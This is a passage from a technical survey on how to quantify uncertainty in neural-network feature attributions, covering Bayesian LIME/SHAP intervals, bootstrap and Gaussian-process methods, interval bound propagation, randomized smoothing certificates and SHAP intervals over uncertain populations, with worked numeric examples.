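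For example, suppose a network with one input computes sin(x), and a user wants to explain it at x = 0, where the derivative is 1. The user samples perturbations uniformly between −a and a, weights them equally and fits a line. As the number of perturbations grows, the slope of the line approaches 3(sin a − a cos a)/a³. The table lists this slope for three windows, the approximate half-width of a 95% interval, and the root mean squared error of the line.

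| Window | Slope of the best line | Half-range, 100 perturbations | Half-range, 10,000 perturbations | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| −π to π | 0.304 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.44 |
| −2π to 2π | −0.076 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.65 |

In the middle row, 10,000 perturbations give a very narrow interval, about 0.299 to 0.309, but every value in it is less than a third of the derivative. In the last row, 100 perturbations are enough to conclude that the slope is negative, although the curve rises at the point being explained. Each interval is a reasonable estimate of the slope of the best-fitting line over its window. It is misleading only if a reader takes that slope to describe the network near x = 0.

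The error of 0.65 in the last column is a warning, since it is almost as large as the typical size of the sine curve, 0.71. But the error doesn't measure how wrong the slope is. The best line for x² between −1 and 1 is flat, which matches the derivative at 0 exactly, yet its error is 0.30.

A user study gives some evidence that the error term is useful. Slack and colleagues explained 15 MNIST images using different numbers of perturbations. For each image, they chose one BayesLIME explanation by the error term and one LIME explanation by LIME's usual measure of fit. They then hid the features that each explanation ranked highest and asked 31 people to name the digit. People misidentified the digit 30.7% of the time with the BayesLIME choice and 25.7% with the LIME choice, so the explanations chosen by the error term highlighted somewhat more informative parts of the image.

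*OptiLIME* (2020) reports that a smaller window (a narrower LIME kernel) makes the linear model more faithful but the explanation less stable from one run to the next. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient's sign can change with the kernel width, as in the table above, and recommends large widths because very small ones drive all the coefficients to zero. For tabular data, LIME replaces each number with an indicator of whether it falls in the same bin as the original value. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that the resulting local error generally stays above zero, even when the model being explained is linear.

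SHAP values need to be interpreted differently, because a linear model can fit poorly and still have the right coefficients. For f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), KernelSHAP gives each feature 1/2, which is its exact SHAP value. But the linear model predicts 1/2 for a coalition with one feature, where the true output is 0. BayesSHAP treats these errors as random noise, so it reports intervals of positive width even after it has evaluated all four coalitions, which determine the SHAP values exactly.

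Nonlinearity also causes KernelSHAP's sampling error. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if the value function is linear, the estimate is exact once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine every coefficient. If the function is nonlinear, the estimate depends on which coalitions are sampled.

### Coverage depends on what counts as the truth

In their main test, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often the intervals contained the true coefficients. For two image networks, coverage was between 91.4% and 97.2% for BayesLIME and between 89.2% and 98.4% for BayesSHAP, depending on the class of image. For random forests on two tabular datasets, coverage was 95.5% and 96.9% for BayesLIME, and 87.9% and 89.6% for BayesSHAP.

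The "true" coefficients in this test came from the same linear regression with 10,000 perturbations. The results therefore show that the intervals account for sampling error well, but the test could not have detected approximation error. In the sine example with the widest window, nearly every interval would contain −0.076, so the method would pass this test.

Good coverage also depends on the weak prior. When Slack and colleagues gave BayesLIME a prior equivalent to 100 earlier observations with almost no error, coverage fell to 72.2%. A prior of the same strength but with large assumed errors raised coverage to 100%, because the intervals became so wide that they always contained the true value.

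Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, examined a further source of error, the rounding of model outputs. They studied models that read a text and return a probability for each option on a list, and analysed single decisions as exact coalition games with the words of the text as features. One of these models is available only through an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals. When probabilities were rounded this way, none of the methods they tested gave calibrated intervals for the effect of a word.

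Rounding error does not average out, because the same coalition always gives the same rounded output. Further sampling therefore narrows the interval around the Shapley values of the rounded model.

### Intervals from a fixed set of outputs

Sometimes nobody can query the network at all, and only a stored set of inputs and outputs is available. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, developed a bootstrap method for this case. The bootstrap repeats a calculation on many random subsets of the data and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. Their version works as follows:

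1. Find the m stored inputs closest to the one being explained.
2. Draw a random subset of them, such as 90%, and fit a polynomial to their outputs.
3. Record the polynomial's derivative with respect to each feature at the input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the derivatives.

Ahn and colleagues tested the method on a known function of two continuous and two categorical features, built from a sine, a cosine and a tangent. The function's true derivatives are available, so approximation error counts against an interval here, unlike in the original BayesLIME test. Across many settings, they compared each method's coverage with the average width of its intervals. BayesLIME's coverage exceeded 0.8 only when its intervals were impractically wide. Coverage for standard regression intervals also levelled off at around 0.8, while the bootstrap's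 coverage kept rising as its intervals widened.

BayesLIME was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It was designed to query the model as often and as close to the input as necessary, which keeps approximation error small. Ahn and colleagues restricted it to the stored data, though they also let it fit polynomials instead of straight lines. They state that they aimed to show that methods built for full access may fail without it, not to prove the bootstrap better in general. The result still helps explain the failure, because distant data points create the same problem as a wide LIME kernel.

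The bootstrap has no guaranteed coverage either, so Ahn and colleagues avoid the term "confidence interval". The width of its intervals depends partly on the settings. Larger subsets overlap more and give narrower intervals, and if every subset contained all m points, the width would be zero. A larger neighbourhood can also narrow the intervals by making the fit worse, because a polynomial that is too simple for the region flattens out and varies less between subsets.

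They also applied the method to SAINT, a neural network for tabular data, trained to recognise spam. Words such as "money" and "credit" had high average importance and wide intervals. The true attributions are unknown here, so the experiment does not measure coverage.

### Uncertainty near a complicated decision boundary

BayesLIME examines one input at a time. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation also deserves less trust if the classifier's decision boundary is complicated nearby, because two similar inputs can then have very different explanations. Its method, GPEC, computes explanations for a set of inputs and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the explanation at a new input from those at similar inputs. GPEC reports the prediction's variance as the uncertainty, which is large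 when few of the known explanations come from similar inputs.

GPEC's main novelty is how it measures similarity. It samples points on the decision boundary and estimates the distances between them along the boundary. These equal straight-line distances if the boundary is straight and are longer if it winds back and forth. GPEC treats two inputs as less similar when the boundary near them winds more. It can also add the uncertainty that BayesSHAP or another method reports for each known explanation, combining both sources of uncertainty in one number.

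Hill and colleagues tested this on an artificial classifier whose boundary oscillates faster and faster towards the centre. GPEC's uncertainty was highest in the central region, while BayesLIME and BayesSHAP reported nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. The researchers also used regularization to simplify classifiers, which should reduce the uncertainty. On the German Credit dataset, with a model made of decision trees, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250, while BayesSHAP's barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.018.

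The advantage was less clear for neural networks. With stronger regularization of an MNIST network, GPEC's uncertainty fell by 67%, but BayesLIME's fell by 70% and BayesSHAP's by 68%. On CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs, GPEC's uncertainty hardly changed. These experiments test whether uncertainty changes with the model's complexity. They don't measure how often an interval contains a known attribution, so a high GPEC value is best read as a warning that explanations may change for nearby inputs.

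### Does choosing better perturbations give better intervals?

Random perturbations are often redundant, so choosing perturbations carefully can reduce the number of queries needed. Slack and colleagues proposed focused sampling, which favours perturbations for which the current linear model's predictions are most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, BayesLIME's error term settled within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling.

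Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, object that focused sampling ignores how far a candidate lies from the input. Their method, EAGLE, picks the candidates with the highest value of

π(z) · zᵀVz.

The first factor is larger for perturbations closer to the input, and the second is large if the perturbation switches on features whose coefficients are still uncertain. Suppose V is diagonal, with entries of 0.1 for one feature and 0.01 for another. At equal distance, a perturbation that switches on only the first feature scores ten times as high as one that switches on only the second. Chugh and colleagues show that this choice maximises the expected information gain about the coefficients under the linear model.

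EAGLE starts with 10 random perturbations and adds batches of 10, each chosen from a pool of 1,000 candidates, up to a total of 500. It needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the overall uncertainty about the coefficients as much as BayesLIME did with 500. Its explanations were also more repeatable than BayesLIME's. On MNIST, the average overlap between the top five features in different runs was 0.861 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.765 for BayesLIME. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.825 and 0.755. GLIME, a variant of LIME without intervals, scored higher than both on ImageNet, at 0.920.

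Chugh and colleagues also report tighter 90% credible intervals than BayesLIME for randomly selected cases from two tabular datasets, where the model was a random forest. They did not test whether these intervals contain the true attributions 90% of the time. Their theoretical guarantee does not replace such a test, because it assumes that the model's outputs are a linear function of the perturbation plus random noise, which rules out any error from approximating the model as linear.

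Narrow intervals are also not necessarily accurate here. The matrix V depends on the chosen perturbations and the prior but not on the network's outputs, so EAGLE can shrink it equally fast for a straight function and a strongly curved one. EAGLE's default prior also becomes stronger as the number of features grows, and a stronger prior narrows the intervals by itself. Repeatability doesn't guarantee coverage either, since a line fitted to the sine curve over the widest window would have nearly the same negative slope in every run.

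The best evidence that narrow intervals indicate accurate estimates comes from an experiment by Slack and colleagues on a function with two inputs that is linear within each quadrant. They knew the true coefficients, and BayesLIME's estimates were closer to them when its intervals were narrower. Such a function suits a linear model well, except near the borders between quadrants. A more demanding test would compute exact SHAP values for small neural networks, as Boetius and colleagues do, and compare how often BayesSHAP's intervals contain them with and without EAGLE's sampling rule. Even good coverage would not show whether a network trained on different data would rely on the same features.

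## Bounds that hold for every nearby input

A network can give two nearly identical inputs the same prediction but very different attributions. An applicant could exploit this by slightly adjusting a loan application until gender appears among the main reasons for the decision. An interval can rule out such manipulation if it covers every attribution the network would give within a set distance of the input. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) compute sound intervals of this kind for the input gradient, using about as much computation as four forward passes.

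### Interval arithmetic forward and backward

An ordinary gradient calculation has two passes. The forward pass computes each layer's values from those of the previous layer, and the backward pass multiplies derivatives from the output back to the input. The interval version does the same with ranges:

1. Replace each feature with a range, such as its observed value plus or minus a radius ε. Together, these ranges form a box around the input.
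2. Run interval arithmetic forward through the network to find the range of inputs to each activation function.
3. Note which derivatives each activation function can have over its range. A ReLU's derivative is 1 if its input range lies above zero and 0 if the range lies below zero. If the range includes both signs, the unit is unstable and its derivative gets the range from 0 to 1.
4. Start at the output with a derivative of 1 and work backward, multiplying by each layer's weights and by the derivative ranges from step 3.
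5. Read off the ranges at the input, which bound the gradient at every point in the box.

For f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (0.4, 0.4), the ReLU's input is −0.2, so the unit is off and both derivatives are 0. With a radius of 0.05, each feature lies between 0.35 and 0.45, and the ReLU's input lies between −0.3 and −0.1. The unit stays off throughout the box, so the gradient is 0 everywhere in it.

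With a radius of 0.15, each feature lies between 0.25 and 0.55, and the ReLU's input lies between −0.5 and 0.1. The unit is now unstable, so the interval for each derivative is [0, 1]. This bound is tight, because the derivatives are 0 at the centre of the box and 1 at the corner (0.55, 0.55). The interval jumps to [0, 1] at a radius of 0.1, where the box reaches the line x1 + x2 = 1.

The same procedure can cover a box of weights, which matters because someone could alter a network slightly so that it predicts as well as before but its explanations no longer show what it relies on. Wicker and colleagues let each weight w vary between w − γ|w| and w + γ|w|. For f at exactly (0.4, 0.4), suppose both weights and the constant can vary by 10%. The ReLU's input is then at most 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.02, so the gradient remains 0. If they can vary by 15%, the input can reach 0.07 and the unit may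 switch on. Each derivative then lies in [0, 1.15], because it equals the feature's weight when the unit is on.

When weights and values both vary, the procedure must multiply ranges together. For centres a and c with half-ranges r and s, Wicker and colleagues use ac ± (|a|s + r|c| + rs). This rule can give loose bounds even when neither range is centred on zero, although they describe it as exact in that case. For example, it gives [−1, 9] for the product of [1, 3] and [1, 3], which can never be less than 1. The bounds are still sound, and the rule is easier to use in training than one that compares all four products of the endpoints. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the backward pass to gradients with respect to the weights, to give guarantees about corrupted training data.

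### Why the intervals widen

A larger radius widens the interval partly because the gradient varies more over a larger box, and partly because interval arithmetic overestimates that variation. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its derivative is always 1. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, both ReLUs are unstable and each contributes a derivative between 0 and 1, which gives the interval [0, 2]. This interval is too wide because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, even though one is on exactly when the other is off.

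Depth makes this worse because interval arithmetic ignores relations between the values entering each layer. Suppose one layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the next adds the two results. The output is 2·x1, so its half-range should be 2ε, but interval arithmetic gives 4ε because it doesn't cancel the x2 terms. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect in linear networks with random initial weights. In a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, the exact output range is on average 5.6% as wide as the computed one. With four layers of that size, the average is at most 0.3%.

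These results for the output also matter for the gradient. When the forward ranges are too wide, more ReLUs are classed as unstable, and the backward pass multiplies their derivative ranges through every earlier layer. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reduces this loss of precision by using linear bounds in the backward pass too, much as VeriSHAP does for outputs.

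### Training for narrow intervals

The endpoints of the intervals depend on the weights in a differentiable way, so training can narrow them. Wicker and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × (sum of the gradient intervals' widths).

The penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the box, which means the network is linear there. In a test with two features, strong penalties turned a curved decision boundary into a straight line.

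On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, the average width was 10.199 after standard training. Training the network to keep its predictions stable reduced this to 0.026, and training on the gradient intervals reduced it by roughly another factor of 100. The loss in accuracy varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, German Credit | income, credit rating | none |
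| MNIST | handwritten digits | 2% for each 0.01 of training radius |
| PneumoniaMNIST | chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | blood cells | 20% |

In return, training on the gradient intervals provided guarantees that standard training did not. For many of the medical images, Wicker and colleagues proved that no change of up to 0.025 per pixel value could make the gradient resemble a bright square in a corner of the image. For a fully connected MNIST network, they proved this for every possible image. The dataset may partly explain that result, since the corners of MNIST images are nearly always black and a network loses little accuracy by ignoring them. Ruling out one target explanation also requires much less than determining the sign or rank of every pixel's attribution.

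Mao and colleagues explain why narrow intervals can reduce accuracy. In a two-layer linear network, interval arithmetic is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs that describe how inputs affect outputs can then be chosen freely. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against adversarial examples reached 81.2% accuracy, but its exact output range was only 0.1% as wide as the range computed with interval arithmetic. Training on interval bounds raised this ratio to 80.3% and lowered accuracy to 63.0%.

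Training with tighter bounds creates harder optimisation problems. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods for training provably robust networks are based on interval arithmetic.

The approach has so far worked only on fairly small networks. Wicker and colleagues handled convolutional networks with over half a million parameters, but their method does not cover two common types of layer, pooling and batch normalisation. For large image classifiers such as VGG16, the bounds were too loose to prove anything.

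### Narrow intervals for features a network should ignore

The penalty is less restrictive if it applies only to features that should not matter, because the network can still respond to the others in any way. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, 2025) use it against shortcut learning, in which a network relies on incidental clues such as a coloured plaster next to a harmless mole. People or software first mark the irrelevant features in each training example. The method, Cert-R4, then varies only those features within a box, bounds their gradients, and penalises the largest possible deviation.

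If the gradient over the marked features never exceeds δ in length, moving those features a distance d can change the output by at most δ × d.

Ghitu and colleagues tested this on two datasets with artificial shortcuts and on several real ones. In Decoy MNIST, each image has a grey patch in one corner whose shade reveals the digit in the training data but not in the test data. Decoy DERM does the same with skin images. The real datasets include ISIC, which has photographs of skin lesions, and Plant, which has images of leaves. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of test images where it did worst, and the average width of the gradient intervals for the marked features.

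| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Cert-R4 | Width, standard | Width, Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 94.7% | 497 | 0.93 |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4% | 78.1% | 6,742 | 1.30 |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 71.5% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Plant | 52.5% | 82.3% | 4,011 | 89 |

Here, training on gradient intervals raised accuracy because the network could no longer rely on misleading clues. The intervals narrowed mostly on the features marked as irrelevant, as intended. On Decoy MNIST, the average width for the relevant features was still 39.4, over 40 times the width for the marked ones.

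The ISIC results show that a narrow interval can also result from poor learning. An older method that penalises the gradient only at the training examples gave an average width of 0.0017, compared with 0.90 for Cert-R4. But its average accuracy was 72.5%, lower than the 82.0% for standard training and 85.4% for Cert-R4. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that this network had become insensitive to both relevant and irrelevant features.

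Cert-R4 is also sensitive to architecture. Its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers added or removed layers, although the intervals stayed narrow. They attribute this partly to the looseness of interval arithmetic in large networks, and suggest relaxing the penalty during training. For ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, they used only versions that search for bad cases by sampling or gradient ascent. These versions can miss the worst case, so they do not give sound bounds.

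### EVA: one score from two verified bounds

Verified bounds can also help compute an ordinary attribution. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues present EVA in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*. EVA scores a region of an image by how much harder it becomes to change the prediction when that region stays fixed. It first bounds every class's score over a box around the image, then subtracts the predicted class's lower bound from the highest upper bound of any other class. If this difference, called the "adversarial overlap", is negative, every image in the box gets the same prediction.

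Suppose a network predicts "dog". If all pixels can vary, the bounds might allow the "dog" score to fall to 4 and the "cat" score to rise to 6, an overlap of 2. With the dog's head held fixed, the bounds might be 5 and 4.5, an overlap of −0.5. The head's EVA score is the difference between the two overlaps, 2.5.

This score is a single number with no interval. Each overlap is an upper bound on the true value, but the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. EVA guarantees only that the calculation covers every perturbation in the box.

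Tighter bounds still improve the scores. On MNIST, switching from interval arithmetic to a combination of methods lowered the average overlap from 4.58 to 1.55. Fel and colleagues also measured how quickly the prediction weakened when they deleted the highest-scoring regions first, and this result improved from 0.148 to 0.089 (lower is better). For ImageNet, a large photo dataset, they estimated the ranges at the network's second-to-last layer by sampling and used verified bounds only after that. Sampling can miss extreme values, so this version has no guarantee.

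### Certifying one pixel at a time

Randomized smoothing avoids bound propagation entirely. It adds random noise to the input many times and derives a guarantee from how consistent the results are, so it works with any network and any attribution method. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to each pixel of an attribution map:

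1. Make 100 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Compute an attribution map for each copy, marking the top K% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. For each pixel, test whether one of the two labels has a probability above a threshold τ under the noise.
4. If so, certify the pixel as important (1) or unimportant (0). Otherwise, leave it undecided.

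Marking the pixels turns the attribution map into a segmentation, in which every pixel belongs to a class. This let Anani and colleagues use an existing guarantee for segmentation models. A certified pixel keeps its label for any change to the image that is smaller than the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The default settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, give R = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

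The formula follows from how much the noise distributions around the original and shifted images overlap. If a label has probability p under noise around the original image, its probability after a shift of length d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This bound exceeds one half when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the same label remains the more common one. Because the probabilities are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

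A radius of 0.10 is very small for a whole image, because it limits the square root of the sum of squared changes over all 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all change equally, each can change by only 0.00026, about a fifteenth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. If only one value changes, it can change by up to 0.10.

An undecided pixel's label could be 0 or 1, so the certificate establishes less when more pixels are undecided. Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs with five classifiers. At the input layer of ResNet-18, nearly all pixels were undecided for most gradient-based methods. RISE, which averages the network's outputs over thousands of random masks, had the fewest undecided pixels, followed by LRP, which passes the output score backward through the layers by fixed rules. Larger radii require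 more noise, and they generally left more pixels undecided.

The choice of K can distort this measure. If K is 5, a random attribution map leaves each pixel outside the top 5% in 95% of copies. This exceeds the 75% threshold, so with enough copies the method would certify every pixel as unimportant. If K is 50, a random map would leave every pixel undecided. A low undecided share is therefore meaningful only if the method also certifies some pixels as important.

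A map can be uninformative even when most of its pixels are certified. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients at the last spatial layer of the convolutional networks, they could certify most pixels, but the maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To test whether certified pixels were in the right place, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and explained one class at a time. The pixels certified as important for these gradients fell in the correct photograph about as often as chance would predict. With K = 10, nearly all the pixels certified as important for RISE and LRP fell in the correct photograph.

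Pixels can also remain undecided because there are too few samples. When the researchers raised τ to 0.95, no method certified any pixels, and with 100 copies none could have. If the true probability of agreement is 0.95, all 100 copies agree with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, which is too high for a test at the 0.001 level. Certifying a single pixel would take at least 135 copies, all in agreement.

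### Is it still the same model?

Randomized smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged, but its certificates describe the classifier's attributions for noisy copies of an image rather than for the original. With σ = 0.15, the noise added to each copy typically has a total length of 58, nearly 600 times the radius for which the guarantee holds. If a pixel matters in the original image but rarely reaches the top K% in noisy copies, the method would certify it as unimportant.

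Averaging gradients over nearby inputs has a similar effect. The unit is on in one eighteenth of the box of radius 0.15 around (0.4, 0.4), so the average derivative of f over the box is 1/18, or about 0.056, although f does not have that derivative at any input.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) defines the explanation gap as the difference between a network's gradients and those of its smoothed substitute. The paper estimates this gap from how much smoothing changes the average spatial frequency of the gradient map, which is higher for grainier maps. For a convolutional network trained on photographs, averaging over noisy inputs lowered this frequency by 27%. A network trained with a smooth version of the ReLU had about half the first network's frequency before any averaging, and averaging then changed it by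 less than 3%. The second network's plain gradients have no explanation gap, but they don't explain the first network.

Researchers disagree about whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that if a model's behaviour changes abruptly, its attributions should too. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a constant explanation is the least sensitive but explains nothing. By contrast, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports that moderate smoothing usually made attributions better at predicting how the output responds to perturbations. Both can be right, since an average slope may predict the effect of a sizeable change better than the slope at one point, while describing that point less accurately.

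If an organisation trains a network to have narrow attribution intervals and then uses it, the intervals describe the model that makes the decisions, and the only question is whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable. But an auditor who has to explain a network already in use cannot replace it with a retrained one.

Wicker and colleagues deliberately biased the labels of the Adult and German Credit datasets, then measured how much of the total gradient fell on the sensitive feature. The share was larger in networks trained for narrow intervals, which the researchers interpret as better detection of bias. But the networks they compared had learned different functions, so the larger share could also mean that those trained for narrow intervals relied more on the sensitive feature.

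## SHAP intervals when the population or the training data are uncertain

Boetius and colleagues' VeriSHAP bounds hold for one fixed set of replacement values, but the population they are drawn from is rarely known exactly. The training data are another source of uncertainty, because a few more examples could have changed the model's predictions. Researchers have computed SHAP intervals for both kinds of uncertainty, mostly for decision trees and other models whose SHAP values are easy to compute.

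### The SHAP polynomial

Cifuentes and colleagues study classifiers whose features and outputs are all either 0 or 1. They assume that the features are independent, so the population has a product distribution. This distribution is fully described by one probability p_x for each feature x, the share of cases in which x equals 1.

Their example is a classifier with three features, x, y and z. It accepts an input, by outputting 1, if at most one feature equals 1. The input to explain is (0, 0, 0). The table gives the marginal contribution of z to each coalition.

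| Coalition | Weight | Marginal contribution of z |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | p_z(p_x + p_y − 2p_x·p_y) |
| x | 1/6 | p_y·p_z |
| y | 1/6 | p_x·p_z |
| x and y | 1/3 | 0 |

In the second row, x stays at 0, so the classifier rejects the input only if y and z both equal 1. This has probability p_y·p_z, and fixing z at 0 removes the risk. In the last row, x and y both stay at 0 and the classifier accepts whatever z is. The weighted sum of the four contributions is the SHAP value of z:

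φ_z = p_z(3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x·p_y) / 6.

Cifuentes and colleagues call this function the SHAP polynomial. It grows with p_z, because a value of 0 for z is more informative in a population where z is usually 1. If p_x and p_y are both 1/2 and p_z is 3/4, z scores 0.25 and the other two features score about 0.19 each. If p_z falls to 1/4, z scores 0.08 and the others 0.15 each, so z drops from first place to last although the classifier and the input are the same.

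### Why the extremes lie at the corners

Suppose we know each probability only to within an interval. These intervals form a box of possible populations. A feature's SHAP interval runs from its lowest to its highest SHAP value across the populations in that box.

To find these extremes, it is enough to check the corners of the box, where every probability is at one end of its interval. This is because the SHAP polynomial is multilinear, meaning that no probability appears squared or to a higher power. If all the probabilities but one are fixed, the score is a linear function of the remaining one, so it is highest at an end of that probability's interval. We can therefore start anywhere in the box and reach a corner by moving one probability at a time to an end of its interval, without ever lowering the score. The same argument works for the minimum.

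In the paper's first example box, p_x lies between 1/3 and 1/2, p_y is exactly 1, and p_z lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the box has four corners.

| p_x | p_z | SHAP value of z |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/36 ≈ 0.139 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/27 ≈ 0.296 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/18 ≈ 0.278 |

The SHAP interval of z is [5/36, 8/27], which is a tight bound.

The right corner isn't always obvious in advance, because which end of one interval to use can depend on the values of all the other probabilities. In this box, a higher p_x lowers the score of z, but it would raise the score if p_y were below 3/4.

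### Ambiguous signs, irrelevance and dominance

A feature's sign is ambiguous if its SHAP value is positive for one population in the box and negative for another. This can happen even in a very small decision tree, such as one that copies x when z is 0 and copies y when z is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0), the SHAP value of z is p_z(p_x − p_y)/2. If p_z is 1/2 and the other two probabilities can each range from 0.4 to 0.6, the SHAP value lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

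Cifuentes and colleagues call a feature potentially irrelevant if its score is zero for at least one population in the box. The feature z in the last example meets this definition because its score is zero whenever p_x equals p_y. But z still determines which feature the classifier copies, so a SHAP value of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature.

One feature dominates another if its score is at least as high for every population in the box. This can be true even if their intervals overlap, since both scores depend on the same population. In the three-feature classifier, suppose that p_x is 0.4, p_z is 0.5 and p_y is completely unknown. The SHAP interval is about [0.10, 0.17] for x and [0.10, 0.22] for z, so the first lies entirely inside the second. But the score of z minus the score of x is

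φ_z − φ_x = p_y(p_z − p_x) / 2 = p_y / 20,

which is never negative. Thus z dominates x, with a tie only if p_y is 0.

In general, one can test whether one feature dominates another by computing the difference between their SHAP polynomials at every corner of the box and checking whether it changes sign. The corners are enough because the difference is also multilinear. In the first example box, the difference between the SHAP scores of z and x ranges from −1/12 to 1/6, so neither feature dominates the other.

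### The cost of checking every corner

The number of corners in a box doubles with each uncertain probability, so eight features give 256 corners and 30 give more than a billion. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a SHAP value can reach a given threshold is NP-complete for decision trees. This means that no method is fast on all inputs, unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. A "yes" is easy to verify by computing the SHAP value at the right corner, but nobody knows a fast way to find that corner.

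Ambiguous sign and potential irrelevance are also NP-complete for decision trees. Dominance is coNP-complete, so a "no" answer is the one that is easy to verify, by giving a corner where the order is reversed. These problems are hard even though the SHAP values of a decision tree are easy to compute for any single product distribution.

The proof encodes vertex cover, a known hard problem, in a decision tree. The problem is to decide whether a small set of points in a graph can touch every line. Each point becomes a feature, and setting a feature's probability to 0 puts its point in the set. Each untouched line lowers the score a lot, and each additional point in the set lowers it a little. A fast method for finding the highest score could therefore also determine whether a small enough set exists. The tree needs only one accepting path per line, plus one more, so finding the highest score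 can be hard even for trees of modest size.

### How much data does a stable ranking need?

Cifuentes and colleagues measured how wide SHAP intervals are on California Housing, a dataset of 20,640 groups of housing blocks. They converted its eight features to 0 or 1, mostly by whether a value was above average, and trained a decision tree to predict whether house prices were above average. The tree was right 80% of the time.

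They built the box by drawing five random samples of the data and computing the share of ones for each feature in each sample. The interval for each feature's probability was the median of its five shares, plus or minus their standard deviation. Larger samples vary less, so they give a smaller box. They then computed the SHAP polynomials for 20 randomly chosen entries at all 256 corners of the box.

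For one of these entries, median income and closeness to the ocean were clearly the top two features, even when each sample contained only 0.4% of the data. Their order was undecided at that sample size because their intervals overlapped and median income scored higher at 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, the intervals separated and closeness to the ocean came first. At 0.4%, house age dominated longitude, latitude and population even though its interval overlapped theirs, because it did not score below any of them at any corner.

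Ranking all eight features reliably needed much more data. With samples of 12.8%, the full order still depended on the population for 10 of the 20 entries, even though each sample holds about 2,600 records and the share of records in which a typical feature equals 1 varies by only about one percentage point. The order of the top three was more stable, though still undecided for 4 of the 20 entries with samples of 6.4%. Many of the reversals in the full rankings probably involve features with similar, small scores, which few users would need to rank.

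The SHAP intervals are only as reliable as the box. Cifuentes and colleagues give no confidence level for the box, and even if it were made of eight independent 95% intervals, all eight would contain their true probabilities only 66% of the time.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Longitude and latitude are closely related in California because the state runs diagonally along the coast, so the real population is outside the box at any sample size. Allowing for dependence would require more computation, since exact SHAP values are hard to compute under some simple distributions with dependent features, even for trivial classifiers.

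### Uncertain populations and neural networks

The corner rule also holds for neural networks with binary inputs and independent features, because multilinearity comes from the product distribution rather than the model. However, the fast calculation at each corner doesn't carry over. Marzouk and colleagues proved that exact SHAP values are hard to compute for many kinds of neural network.

In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León (2023) avoid this for small binarized networks, whose weights and signals take only two values. They translate the network into a logical formula and then into a circuit. At most one input of each "or" gate can be true at a time, so the gate's probability is the sum of its inputs' probabilities. The inputs of each "and" gate share no features, so their probabilities multiply. They can then compute SHAP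 values for any product distribution in time polynomial in the circuit's size.

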